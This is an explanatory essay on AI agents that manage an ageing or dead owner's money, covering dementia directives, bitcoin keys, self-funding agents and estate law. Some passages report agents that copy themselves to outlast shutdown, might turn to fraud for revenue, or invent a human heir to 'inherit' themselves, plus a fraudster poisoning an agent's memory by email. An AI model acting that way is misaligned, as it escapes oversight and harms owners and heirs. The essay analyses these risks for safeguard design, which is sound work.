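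Other people can also steer the AI agent. A fraudster on the telephone might only need to get Ruth to read one sentence aloud to it. A relative beside her could suggest what to ask for, and the request would still come from her device in her own words. A human attorney can catch some of this. Trendl and colleagues found that reports of fraud jumped in the month attorneys registered with the bank, either because fraud had prompted the registration or because the attorneys discovered it when they looked. But the attorney may be the one stealing, so Nicholas warns families against giving anyone unrestricted access to an account.

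### Margo's earlier wishes and Ruth's greenhouse

Suppose Ruth anticipated some of this. Her original order lets her start spending her savings whenever she says so. While she was well, she added that if a doctor diagnosed her with dementia, the AI agent should refuse any request to spend them, however often she asked. Three years later she has moderate dementia and wants $20,000 for a greenhouse. She asks for it most days and happily reads seed catalogues for hours. If the agent follows her added instruction, it resists its own principal, which is the opposite of what a corrigible AI does.

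Philosophers have argued over a similar conflict in medicine. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She liked peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and enjoyed holding a mystery novel although she lost her place in it. Dworkin imagined that Margo, when well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. The question is whether doctors should follow the document and let her die of a treatable disease, even though she is now cheerful.

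Dworkin thought that respecting Margo's autonomy required following her earlier decision to refuse treatment. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of eating a sandwich, from critical interests, which are a person's convictions about what makes their life as a whole good. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by these convictions. Margo could no longer do that, so the decision she had made while she was capable should stand. Dworkin allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but he thought treatment would violate her autonomy.

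The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives the earlier Margo too much power over the present one. People who sign such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them, and unlike other patients, they can't reconsider when they find out. Many take life as it comes and don't care much about how their life story ends. She also doubted that the earlier Margo was entitled to decide for someone so changed, and thought the state had good reason to protect a contented patient whose life was at stake.

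The conflict is less severe when it concerns money. Ruth's life doesn't depend on having a greenhouse, and $20,000 is less than 1% of her $3 million. Dresser's argument seems strong here, because the greenhouse would please Ruth every day, while another $20,000 in the brokerage account would do nothing for her. Even Dworkin's view might permit the purchase if she added the line because she feared fraud, since buying a greenhouse wouldn't defeat that purpose. But if she was saving every dollar for a cause that gave her life meaning, his view would support refusing.

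Dworkin's argument also assumes that people with dementia have lost the ability to form convictions about their lives. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many can still value things, or think them worth caring about, when they can no longer plan for them. Ruth may still care deeply about growing things even if she can't compare builders' prices. She would then need help with the builders rather than a refusal.

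### Three rules for the $20,000

An AI agent could follow Ruth's earlier order, follow her present wish, or ask a person she had named. The greenhouse case alone is too easy a test, so the table also includes a fraudster posing as her bank and Ruth ordering a second greenhouse because she has forgotten buying the first.

| Rule | Greenhouse | Fraudster's request | Greenhouse ordered again |
|---|---|---|---|
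| Follow the earlier order | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Follow the present wish | Pays | Pays | Pays twice |
| Ask a named human | Pays if the human agrees | Probably refuses | Probably pays once |

Following the earlier order stops the fraud, but it would also refuse Ruth a hearing aid. Following her present wish respects Ruth as she is now, but exposes her savings to anyone who can talk her into a request. Asking a human works best because a human can find out what the money is for. It also fits the law, since the uniform Act tells an attorney to follow the principal's reasonable expectations where the attorney knows them and otherwise to act in her best interest. Daniel couldn't ignore the added line, but he could reasonably conclude that Ruth wrote it with fraudsters in mind.

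The named human may have a stake in the answer. If Ruth names her daughter, who expects to inherit, the daughter may eventually receive whatever Ruth doesn't spend. The Act tolerates some conflicts of this kind because most attorneys are relatives, but it lets a wide range of people, including carers and even a broker asked to accept the power, ask a court to review what the attorney has done. The named human may also be ill or on holiday, so Ruth should name a successor. She could also set an amount, perhaps $1,000 a month, that she can spend without anyone's permission.

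### Supported decision-making

Under all three rules, once Ruth's capacity fails, something or someone else must decide whether her wish counts. By contrast, Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognizes that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, including the right to control their own financial affairs, and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it. In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention called on states to replace guardianship and similar systems with supported decision-making. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee wants decisions to rest on the best interpretation of their will and preferences, not on what others think is good for them. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

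The first step would be to find out what help Ruth needs to decide about the greenhouse herself. An AI agent could be good at providing that help. It could explain the price in plain words, compare it with what she has, remind her that she already ordered a greenhouse last week, and ask again on another day at an hour when she is usually clear. The uniform Act counts an impairment as incapacity only if it prevents someone from managing their property "even with the use of technological assistance", so Ruth might keep her legal capacity for longer with an AI agent, as long as it helps her decide rather than deciding for her.

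However, a supporter can steer the person they are helping. An AI agent told to save money could describe the greenhouse in a way that puts Ruth off it, and she would have trouble noticing. Article 12 requires safeguards against undue influence, which for Ruth might mean that Daniel or an independent adviser reads some of her conversations with the AI agent. The same safeguards justify holding a payment to a stranger on the telephone, since respecting Ruth's wishes doesn't require paying someone who has deceived her.

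Supported decision-making doesn't fully settle the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser either. The psychiatrist George Szmukler points out that a person's will, meaning their settled values, can conflict with their current preferences, and the convention does not specify which should prevail. When the stakes are low, as with the greenhouse, the current preference should usually prevail. Ruth's earlier values have a better claim if she now wants to give away all $3 million, because she would have nothing left to pay for her care.

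## Cryptocurrency and self-funding software after the holder's death

Ruth's broker can freeze her account after she dies, but no company can freeze the $1 million in cryptocurrency that she keeps in self-custody. If she holds it all in bitcoin, what happens to the coins depends on who else has her key.

### How a secret key controls coins

Bitcoin wallet software generates a private key, a very large random number. It then calculates a public key from the private key, and an address from the public key (El Khatib and Legout, 2025, *Bitcoin Burn Addresses*). Today's computers can't work backwards from the address to the private key in any practical amount of time, so the wallet's owner can safely give the address to anyone who wants to pay them.

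To spend coins, the wallet uses the private key to produce a digital signature, and the network's computers check that the signature is valid but not who made it. According to *Navigating Bitcoin Storage*, a guide from the bitcoin company River, whoever controls the key can spend the coins, and nobody can undo a payment. Many wallets let the owner back up the keys as a list of 12 or 24 words.

If only Ruth knew the words, nobody can move her coins after she dies. Anyone can still see them on the public ledger, and her personal representative has a legal right to them, but a court can't order a bank to release them because no bank holds them. If Ruth's AI agent also has the key, it can go on trading and spending after her death, because its signatures are as valid as hers.

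In the second case, if the only surviving copy of the key is on the server that runs the AI agent, wiping the server to stop the trading would make the $1 million inaccessible. The representative needs to copy the key or have the coins sent elsewhere first.

Ruth could have avoided both results by splitting control. Bitcoin allows wallets that need, for example, two keys out of three to make a payment. If Ruth, her nephew Daniel and a lawyer each held one key, the other two could still move the coins after her death. An AI agent with a copy of Ruth's key could not spend anything alone. Other owners rely on inheritance contracts or inactivity switches, which pass coins on after the owner has been inactive for a long time.

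### QuadrigaCX and other missing fortunes

QuadrigaCX was a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange that held coins for its clients. In January 2019 it announced that its founder, Gerald Cotten, had died in India the previous month. It closed within weeks, owing about C$215 million to more than 76,000 clients. Many people assumed that the money still existed and that only Cotten had known the keys.

*QuadrigaCX*, a review by Ontario Securities Commission staff, found that most of the money was gone before Cotten died. Clients lost at least C$169 million, or about US$125 million at the exchange rate in BloombergQuint's *Quadriga Downfall Stemmed From Founder’s Fraud, Regulators Find*. Cotten had opened accounts under false names, credited them with money that didn't exist, and traded against the exchange's clients. He lost about C$115 million on these trades and covered the losses with other clients'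 deposits. He lost another C$28 million of clients' assets on outside exchanges.

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Where did the Funds go?* leaves C$23 million that its staff could not trace. Even if all of that were coins locked away by Cotten's death, it would be less than 14% of the loss, and the staff thought further trading losses and fees were likely causes. No court has tested these findings, because the founder was dead and the company was bankrupt. Ledger evidence also supports them, though, as The Next Web (2019) reported that five of the exchange's identified bitcoin wallets held a total of just 104 coins. An heir who is missing a key should first check whether the address holds any coins.

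Coins also become inaccessible for reasons other than death. QuadrigaCX had lost more than 67,000 units of another cryptocurrency, ether, worth about C$10 million, to a coding error. Stefan Thomas has only a couple of password guesses left for a bitcoin wallet, according to OneKey's *How Many Bitcoin Are Lost?* (2025). Some coins that appear lost are still accessible. In April 2024 the owner of a wallet that had been inactive for nearly 14 years sent its coins to an exchange, at a profit of more than $3 million (Fortune, 2024).

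The largest dormant cryptocurrency fortune probably belongs to Bitcoin's unidentified inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto. River (2025) cites an estimate of 968,000 coins, or 4.6% of all the bitcoin that can ever exist. Nobody knows whether Nakamoto is dead, has lost the keys, or has chosen not to sell.

### How many coins are lost

El Khatib and Legout produced the lowest figure by counting only coins that nobody could ever have spent. They looked for "burn" addresses, which people make up instead of calculating from a private key, often to spell out a message. A computer model picked out candidates and the researchers checked them by hand. Up to April 2024, they found 7,905 such addresses, holding about 3,198 bitcoin, or 0.016% of the supply. This method can't find Ruth's stranded coins, because her address looks like any other.

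Most estimates instead infer loss from inactivity. CryptoSlate describes River's method, which gives each wallet a probability of being lost that rises with the years since its coins last moved. A wallet with 100 coins and an 80% probability of being lost adds 80 coins to the total. River estimated that about 1.6 million bitcoin had been lost in self-custody, excluding Nakamoto's. It counted another 1.2 million lost by exchanges, but many of those were stolen, and a thief can still spend them.

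The results vary widely because nobody can test these probabilities. *Nearly 4 Million Bitcoins Lost Forever, New Study Says* (Roberts and Rapp, 2017) reported a range of 2.78 to 3.79 million from Chainalysis, a firm that analyses the ledger. Fortune and Chainalysis later found that hundreds of thousands of the coins Chainalysis had classed as lost, because they had not moved since 2014, had moved after all. OneKey, which sells wallets, cites the highest estimate, from a Cane Island study that put losses above 6 million by mid-2025. River's lower figure seems more believable because it allows for owners who are holding their coins for the long term.

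None of these methods can distinguish owners who died from owners who forgot a password. They would also miss the coins of a dead owner whose AI agent keeps trading, because those coins look active.

If a stranded coin's public key is visible on the ledger, a powerful enough quantum computer could use it to work out the private key and unlock the coin. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an evaluation of this threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, estimates that about 2.3 million exposed bitcoin are dormant or lost, so no owner will move them to safer addresses.

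Bitcoin's users are debating what to do about such coins. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out their options. They could leave the rules alone and let attackers take the coins, limit how fast anyone can spend them, or disable any coins that owners don't move by a deadline. The last option would hurt heirs who found Ruth's key after the deadline, but an AI agent with the key could move her coins in time.

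### What an AI agent needs to keep running

To keep running after its owner dies, an AI agent needs a key, an income, a computer to run on and access to an AI model. Other people can cut off each of these, though some are easier to cut off than others.

The wallet's key is the hardest thing to take away from an agent. If a wallet company holds the key, it can refuse to sign transactions. But a designer can put the key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes TEE_HEE, an AI agent with sole control of an account on the social network X and of a wallet for ether. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), its designers set a timed release of the credentials for recovery. Without a timed release, Ruth's representative could hold the server and still not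 get the key. The type of coin also matters. Nobody can freeze bitcoin on its own network, but Hu and Fangting note that issuers can freeze stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar.

The AI agent can earn income only if other people are willing to deal with it. Bitcoin pays no interest, so Ruth's agent has to lend or trade the coins to earn a return, and an exchange can close the agent's account.

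Ruth's AI agent would probably fail first by losing its hosting. If her credit card pays for the server, the host will shut it down soon after the bank cancels the card, even if the agent's wallet holds $1 million. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that banks require identity documents, which software can't obtain, but that software can generate the keys for a cryptocurrency wallet itself. Xu proposes marketplaces where AI agents rent computing and pay directly from their own wallets. Some of these marketplaces already exist, and some sellers of access to AI models also accept cryptocurrency.

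The company behind the model can close the account or retire the model. An AI agent could then switch to a model whose weights anyone can download, but it would need more powerful rented hardware. It would also need to be able to switch without Ruth, who may never have planned for this.

### From vending machines to Spore.fun

The idea of self-funding software is older than today's AI agents. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, imagined a program, built like a computer virus, that would store backup files for customers, charge them in bitcoin, and use the money to rent computers. Similar software could run a network of vending machines and pay people to install and refill them. Bayern thought this was a fairly minor engineering challenge, and that some programmers would build such a business out of interest or to offer a service without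 taking a profit. Courts would still have some power over the software, because they could order someone to break into its computers and seize the keys.

Atsushi Masumori, Norihiro Maruyama and Takashi Ikegami built a small version, which they describe in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024). In 2022 they ran the program, which copied itself, on a blockchain test network, where the money has no real value.

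In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing, launched Spore.fun, a project in which AI agents raised real money to pay for their own computing. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency bought mainly for speculation, and promoted it on X. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create copies of itself with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to destroy itself.

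*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied the experiment through ledger records, more than 17,000 posts and two interviews with its developers. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

Spore.fun's rules barred people from controlling the AI agents, but the agents still depended on people. Their income came from traders betting on the coins they launched, and it shrank when the craze passed. Automated traders bought up new coins immediately, which drove away ordinary buyers, so the developers twice rewrote the launch process. The developers also had a kill switch, and X could suspend any agent's account. Hu and Rong conclude that sealing an agent's key inside a processor does not protect the agent from the platforms it needs.

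In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what an AI agent would need to manage without such help. They say no such agent exists yet, but they think one is possible in the near term because most of the parts are available. Wang, for example, lists Automaton, an open-source program that runs AI agents and can copy itself.

Qu and colleagues think copying is the decisive step. An AI agent on one server stops when the host shuts it down, however much money it holds. An agent that rents new servers and copies itself to them survives as long as it starts copies faster than others remove them.

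### A break-even sum

An AI agent can fund itself if its expected income covers its running costs. Qu and colleagues write this as E[R] ≥ C, where R is revenue and C is the total cost of the model, other software tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. If income falls short, the number of months the agent can keep running is its balance divided by its monthly shortfall.

The sources give few real figures. One developer reported that an AI agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would be $867 a month at the same rate. One company reported running its model for about $1 an hour, or $730 a month. Adding an assumed $170 for servers, fees and failed attempts brings the monthly cost to $900, so a blogging agent with these earnings and costs would lose $33 a month. A balance of $1,000 would cover that loss for 30 months.

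The table also uses a higher cost of $49,000 a year, based on the Bottleneck Labs experiment.

| Starting balance and income | Survival at $900 a month | Survival at $49,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, no income | 5 weeks | 1 week |
| $1,000, earning $867 a month | 30 months | 9 days |
| $114,072 (Spore.fun's survivor), no income | 10.6 years | 2.3 years |
| $1 million (Ruth's bitcoin), no income | 93 years | 20 years |
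| $1 million, earning 5% a year | No limit | No limit, by a narrow margin |

At the lower cost, Ruth's AI agent needs a return of 1.1% a year to cover its expenses. If bitcoin's price fell by 80% and the agent earned nothing afterwards, the remaining $200,000 would still last more than 18 years. Computing is also getting cheaper, so the money may last longer than these estimates. Ruth's AI agent is therefore unlikely to stop for lack of money, and a cancelled card or closed account is much more likely to stop it.

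Hu and Fangting describe an AI agent on a blockchain as something that can go bankrupt but not die, since it freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction and resumes when anyone sends it funds, even decades later. This is true of programs stored on the blockchain itself, but most of an AI agent is usually on an ordinary server, where the hosting company may delete it after a few unpaid bills.

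### Whether behaviour drifts without an owner

Hu and Fangting argue that once nobody corrects an AI agent, small changes in its behaviour build up until the original instruction no longer describes what the agent does. They call such agents "feralized", after domestic animals that have gone wild, and describe a fictional scenario, part of which has already happened.

On Spore.fun, two AI agents called Adam and Eve began with identical code. Each stored the messages it received, and these memories influenced what it wrote next. After two weeks of different conversations, Adam posted that its offspring should have no features for human interaction, while Eve welcomed people's suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' memories and the randomness of language models, not to any intention. People on X also found that an agent would start repeating an insult if they repeated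 it enough.

The experiment shows that an AI agent's behaviour can change without anyone altering its code. However, it involved only one pair of agents, and mainly their posts changed. A developer then turned their disagreement into different rules for the agents' descendants. The developers were present throughout, so the experiment can't show that drift gets worse once an owner is gone.

Qu and colleagues argue that an AI agent trying to maximize revenue may turn to crime if it discovers that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. Their examples are of people using language models for spam and fraud, so what an agent would do by itself remains conjecture. They expect safety training to make this behavior less likely but not to rule it out.

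Copying could make the problem worse even if most AI agents stayed honest. Suppose 95 of 100 agents do honest work and just cover their costs, while five send spam and earn enough to double in number each month. After five months there would be 160 spammers and still 95 honest agents. Nobody has observed this either, and Spore.fun is a poor test of it because its run was short and its developers repeatedly made repairs.

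Ruth's AI agent makes no copies of itself, so this kind of selection can't affect it. Its memory is a more realistic weakness, because it reads her inbox. A fraudster could email it every day for a year recommending a worthless coin, much as people on X repeated their insult. While Ruth was alive, she might have noticed the first odd purchase and stopped the next one. After her death, the agent could keep buying, and nobody could reverse the payments.

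## Detecting a death and handing the AI agent to an executor

A fraudster can keep emailing Ruth's AI agent until someone takes charge of it. Whoever takes charge has to learn that Ruth is dead, stop or limit the agent, get access to it, and decide what to do with it. Families sometimes call this person a digital executor, meaning someone named to deal with a dead person's accounts, data and software. In most places the title gives no legal power by itself, so Ruth's digital executor would also need to be her personal representative or work for the representative.

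### How companies and software learn of a death

A death certificate is the usual proof, but it only helps once somebody sends it to the right company. Kraken's *Deceased client account claims* lists what the cryptocurrency exchange requires from anyone handling a dead customer's account: an official certificate, the document appointing them as representative, photo identification and a signed letter. These checks make fraud harder, but in Ruth's case nobody can pass them until the court appoints a representative on day 40.

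Companies could accept weaker evidence for a pause than for a transfer. The streaming site Kick will secure a dead user's account on the basis of an obituary or a news article, but it asks for stronger proof, such as a death certificate, before it deletes the account or handles any money. A broker could treat AI agents the same way. If the report of Ruth's death is false, she can restart a paused agent with a phone call, but she might never recover $1 million the broker paid to a supposed heir.

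A named contact is faster. Ruth's daughter might know of the death within hours and could tell the AI agent if Ruth had set it up to accept her word. But a contact can lie, or die before Ruth does, so she should name at least two.

An inactivity timer works even if nobody reports the death. Google's Inactive Account Manager lets users choose a limit of 3, 6, 12 or 18 months (Google, 2021). *About Inactive Account Manager* says that Google checks sign-ins, Gmail use, check-ins by Android phones and other activity. When the time runs out, Google notifies up to ten people the user has chosen and can let them download data. However, people stop using their accounts for many reasons besides death, and Google also lets users suspend their accounts during military tours, prison sentences and religious pilgrimages.

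On a blockchain, a program can hold property until enough people sign a statement, called an attestation, that the owner has died. This works without a company or court, but the program only counts signatures and can't check whether the statement is true.

### How long a timer should run

Suppose Ruth presses a button on her phone every so often to show that she is alive, and her AI agent stops if she hasn't pressed it for a set time. In the table, her last press comes just before either a six-week hospital stay or her death, and her $3 million earns 5% a year.

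| Timer | Six weeks in hospital | A death that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Agent stops for 12 days | Agent trades for 30 days and reinvests about $12,000 |
| 90 days | Agent keeps running | Agent trades for 90 days and reinvests about $37,000 |
| 365 days | Agent keeps running | Agent trades for a year and reinvests $150,000 |

An agent that only reinvests should have a short timer, because stopping it by mistake costs Ruth very little. Over the 12 days, about $4,900 of returns would build up uninvested, and she would miss about $4 of growth, or about $40 if the same hospital stay happened every year for ten years. If the agent keeps running after her death, however, it can trade the whole $3 million, and one bad trade could lose $50,000, as in the brokerage example.

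If an AI agent is set to stop when it hasn't heard from its owner for some time, it should wait longer before it stops paying bills. Otherwise, the owner's home insurance might lapse during a hospital stay. The owner could let the agent make new trades for 30 days without contact and pay essential bills for 180. If the agent trades with borrowed money, it also needs permission to close those positions safely before it stops.

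In *WAKE* (2026), an open proposal for handing over AI agents, the owner chooses how long a silence must last before the agent responds. The agent first tries to reach the owner through every available channel, then tries the emergency contacts. It starts the handover only when a designated person confirms the death. Waiting for confirmation is sensible for a handover, but the agent should stop trading earlier, when the silence begins to look suspicious, because the designated person may be hard to reach.

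### Signs of life that come from software

A timer fails if the AI agent's own activity resets it. *InheritableEOA*, a proposal for wallets on the Ethereum blockchain, lets a chosen heir take over a wallet that has sent no transactions for a set period. Any transaction signed with the original key cancels the process. This protects a living owner from a thief who has stolen the heir's key, but if Ruth's AI agent signs one trade a week with her key, the heir can't take over while the trades continue. Google's timer may have the same weakness, since an agent that uses Ruth's phone and reads her Gmail could make her account look active.

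The timer should therefore depend on something that only Ruth can do. In the forum discussion *What happens to wallets when we die?*, one participant suggests a lock that the owner extends by a year each year. If the lock expires, a lawyer or relative can open the wallet. The family would wait a year at most, and about six months on average if the owner is equally likely to die on any day of the year. Ruth would have to keep the key that extends the lock away from her AI agent, which might otherwise extend it as a routine chore.

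Social media activity could also become poor evidence that someone is alive. In December 2025 Meta received a US patent on an AI system that simulates absent users, including those who have died. *Big Tech is Becoming the Executor of the Dead* (Bennett and Bennett, 2026) explains that the system would follow the user's feed, prompt a language model trained on their past activity, and like posts or write comments in their name. Meta may not build the system, but if it did, a friend who saw a new comment from Ruth on day 20 would have no reason to check on her.

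### A fictional standard from 2035

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a fictional blockchain that handles the whole succession. Hu and Fangting presented it as an invented Ethereum technical standard, ERC-42424, dated 20 February 2035, on an imitation of the website where Ethereum's developers publish real ones. They developed it as a game in which a blue team designs rules to keep people in charge of AI agents and a red team attacks the rules. They played both teams, with help from language models. The work is speculative design, so it can show how such rules might fail but gives no evidence of how often they would.

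The draft standard requires every AI agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir, whom the owner can change at any time. When a registry of deaths reports that the owner has died, the heir has a limited period to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, the choice of a new owner goes to a vote among people the network has verified as human. If too few vote, the agent passes to a community-governed commons. The same procedure applies if an owner loses the keys, or if the owner is an online organisation whose members no longer vote.

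The standard leaves open who may declare a death and how the network can tell that an heir is human. The red team's attacks exploit these gaps:

- **False death.** Attackers forge documents or bribe the people who attest to deaths. In the fiction, three attestations cost as much as a used car, and a living woman learns that she has been "dead" for two days and that her AI agents have a new owner.
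- **Suppressed death.** Someone who holds a dead owner's keys blocks reports of the death and keeps collecting the agent's earnings.
- **A motive for killing.** A contract that hands over a valuable agent as soon as a particular person dies rewards whoever arranges the death.
- **An agent that inherits itself.** The AI agent invents a human heir. It buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and names the invented person as its next owner.

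The blue team guards against false reports of death by requiring several independent attesters, who each forfeit a deposit if they lie, and by adding a delay during which the owner can cancel the transfer by proving they are alive. These measures help, but the deposits must be large. If three attesters each risk $50,000, a thief who stands to gain $1 million can repay all three and keep $850,000. Like a timer, a 30-day delay could also run out while Ruth is still in hospital.

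Ordinary inheritance also gives people a motive for killing, but US states generally bar murderers from inheriting from their victims. A contract that transfers property automatically can't apply this rule, and an anonymous heir would be hard to sue afterwards. A will that goes through a court is safer in this respect because a judge can hold back the money while the police investigate.

Hu and Fangting consider self-inheritance the deepest problem because the AI agent follows every rule in the standard. Stronger identity checks help only until software can pass them too. A court could require the heir to appear in person, but this gives up the automatic succession the standard was meant to provide. Ruth's AI agent might have a reason to attempt self-inheritance, since a real heir would probably spend the money the agent was told to save.

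The standard also applies only to AI agents whose designers adopt it, and an heir might refuse to take the agent. The fiction leaves both problems unsolved by design.

### ERC-7878, a real proposal

ERC-7878 is a real and much simpler proposal for passing on tokens, which are units of property that a program on Ethereum records. Ethereum's *EIP-7878 Bequeathable tokens* describes how it works:

1. The owner records a "will" that lists one or more executors and sets a waiting period.
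2. After the death, any one executor announces it and names the address that will receive the tokens.
3. The waiting period begins. The proposal recommends at least 30 days.
4. Any executor can cancel the announcement during this time, and so can the owner if still alive.
5. If nobody cancels, all the tokens go to the named address, and whoever controls it carries out any further transfers.

This "will" names executors but no heirs, so the executor who makes the announcement decides where the tokens go. A dishonest executor could name their own address, and the others would have 30 days to notice and cancel. One stubborn executor could also cancel every announcement. The proposal treats this risk as acceptable and leaves the family to settle the dispute in court and then start again.

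Ruth's larger problem is that her AI agent can sign with her key. It could replace the executors or cancel the announcement of her death, perhaps because it mistook the announcement for fraud. The proposal also has no function to freeze the tokens during the waiting period, so the agent could trade them or send them elsewhere. Ruth could give the agent a separate key that can trade but can't change the will or cancel an announcement. None of this would help with her bitcoin, because ERC-7878 covers only Ethereum tokens whose programs adopt it.

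### Stopping the AI agent before the court appoints anyone

Ruth's daughter has no authority over the estate on day 1, but she can report the death. Telling the broker on day 1 instead of day 15 would end its trading authority two weeks sooner. She should also tell the AI company and whoever hosts the server.

If that doesn't stop the agent, she can ask a court for help before day 40, and an AI agent trading $3 million without supervision seems a good reason to ask. Under the Uniform Probate Code, a model law on estates that some states have adopted, a court can appoint a special administrator to protect property until the regular representative takes over. In an emergency, the court can do this without first notifying the other heirs.

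The administrator should pause the AI agent before deleting anything. The agent's server may hold the only copy of the bitcoin key, and its logs may be the only full record of what it bought and why. Pausing also gives the administrator time to find out which payments protect the estate, such as insurance on an empty house.

*WAKE* proposes a "caretaker mode" for this period, in which the AI agent stops discretionary tasks, continues critical ones, and delivers any final messages its owner wrote. When a grace period ends, the agent archives its memory, reduces it to a structured summary or deletes itself, whichever the owner chose. The proposal treats that choice as final even if the beneficiaries object, but it can't be final when an estate has to be settled. Ruth's creditors and the tax authorities have claims that her wishes can't override, and her representative may need the records she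 wanted the agent to delete.

### What the law on digital access grants

Most US states have enacted a version of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015). It covers personal representatives, trustees, court-appointed conservators and people who hold a power of attorney, and it tells companies when to give them a user's data. If Ruth left conflicting instructions, the Act ranks them:

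1. Ruth's choice in the company's own online tool, provided that she could change it at any time.
2. Her will, trust, power of attorney or other record, if she didn't use such a tool or the company has none.
3. The company's terms of service, if she left no instructions at all. If the terms don't cover the matter, the Act's default rules apply.

Rhode Island General Laws' *User direction for disclosure of digital assets* (2022) gives the online tool the same priority, which can surprise families. If Ruth named Daniel in Google's tool years ago and her daughter in last month's will, Google should give the data to Daniel. The Uniform Law Commission also holds a person chosen through an online tool to less strict legal duties than an executor.

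The Act treats the contents of messages more strictly than other data. A representative who sends a written request, a death certificate and proof of appointment can normally get a catalogue of messages, which lists who wrote to whom and when. The representative needs Ruth's consent or a court order to read the messages. Bennett and Bennett describe a New York case, *Matter of Serrano*, in which a court gave a surviving spouse the contacts and calendar from a Google account but not the emails.

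It is unclear whether Ruth's conversations with her AI agent count as messages of this kind, since the Act's drafters had email and texts in mind. If they do, a catalogue would show little more than the dates she wrote to the agent. The representative needs to know what she told the agent to do, so Ruth should consent in her will to disclosure of the conversations' contents.

Full access to the data doesn't give the representative power to run the AI agent. The company can choose to provide full access to the account, partial access, or a copy of the data, and the representative can't place or cancel trades with just a copy of Ruth's instructions. The Uniform Law Commission adds in its comments that access to a record doesn't authorize transactions in the underlying property. The representative's power to sell Ruth's shares comes from the law of estates, and the broker will want to see the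 court's document.

The Act also forbids representatives from using their access to impersonate the user. If Ruth's AI agent signs its emails with her name, her daughter shouldn't let it keep doing so.

A representative has more freedom if the AI agent runs on Ruth's own computer. The Act lets someone in charge of her physical property open the files on that computer, and state hacking laws then treat that person as an authorized user. Federal courts may interpret federal hacking law differently. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the Act gives the company 60 days to comply with a complete request, so if the representative applies on day 40, the data may not arrive until day 100.

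### What AI companies offer when a user dies

In *Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI* (2025), Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou reviewed company policies and found that the tools for planning what happens to an account after death covered social media but not AI platforms. OpenAI has since published some help for bereaved relatives, but none of the three companies below publishes a way to hand a working AI agent to an executor.

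| Company | What relatives or representatives can do | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ask it to stop charges or delete the account | A subscription may keep charging |
| Anthropic | Contact support, as there is no published process for deaths | A paid plan renews until someone cancels it |
| Google | Download data if the user chose them, or ask it to close the account | It may delete the account after two years without activity |

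According to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, relatives can ask for help without access to the dead person's email. OpenAI reviews the charge and the deletion request separately. Deletion can't be undone, so Ruth's representative should ask for a copy of her data first. Deletion also may not end everything Ruth started from the account, since OpenAI warns that advertising campaigns may keep running and costing money afterward.

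A representative can't simply take over Ruth's contract. The terms tracker ConductAtlas quotes an OpenAI clause that makes any transfer of a user's rights void, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bar transfers without the company's written permission. Anthropic may close an account after a year of inactivity only if it is unpaid, so this rule wouldn't stop an AI agent on a paid plan. Under the same terms, users must not rely on the service to buy or sell securities, so Ruth would already have been in breach if her trading agent ran on an ordinary Claude account. Closing the account is also awkward, because the steps in Anthropic's *Deleting Claude accounts* begin with the user logging in.

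The terms also assume that the user is watching the agent. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's rules for its autonomous agents, called Dots, require users to set limits on the agents and monitor them, and make users liable for the agents' transactions. If a user dies, OpenAI might still try to recover the cost of those transactions from the estate.

Microsoft once released a dead user's data to relatives who had a death certificate, but Bennett and Bennett report that it now requires a subpoena or court order before it will consider doing so. GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, lets users name a successor, who can ask it to transfer public repositories. If Ruth's agent were a program she had published there, its code could pass to Daniel more easily than the AI account it depends on.

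Van Kempen and colleagues want AI companies to let users decide in advance whether to delete their data or leave it to their heirs, and to delete data within 30 days of an heir's request. That would protect Ruth's privacy. But before deleting the data of an AI agent that handles money, the company should check that the representative has a copy of the transaction records. Otherwise, an heir could use the deletion to hide what the agent did.

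### The representative's duties and risks

From day 40, the representative must take control of Ruth's property, protect it, and manage it with care. Under the Uniform Probate Code, this includes preparing an inventory within three months. The Uniform Law Commission also applies the usual duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality to digital property. The AI agent could help with the inventory, since it has access to all three parts of Ruth's fortune, but the representative should check its list against bank and broker statements.

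A representative who lets the agent keep trading takes a personal financial risk. Any profit after day 40 belongs to the estate, but if the agent loses $50,000 on a bet that a careful investor would have avoided, the heirs can ask a court to make the representative repay it. With even odds of making or losing $50,000, the representative faces an expected loss of $25,000 and no possible gain. Not knowing about the trades is a weak excuse by this stage, because the representative's job includes finding out how the estate's property is being used.

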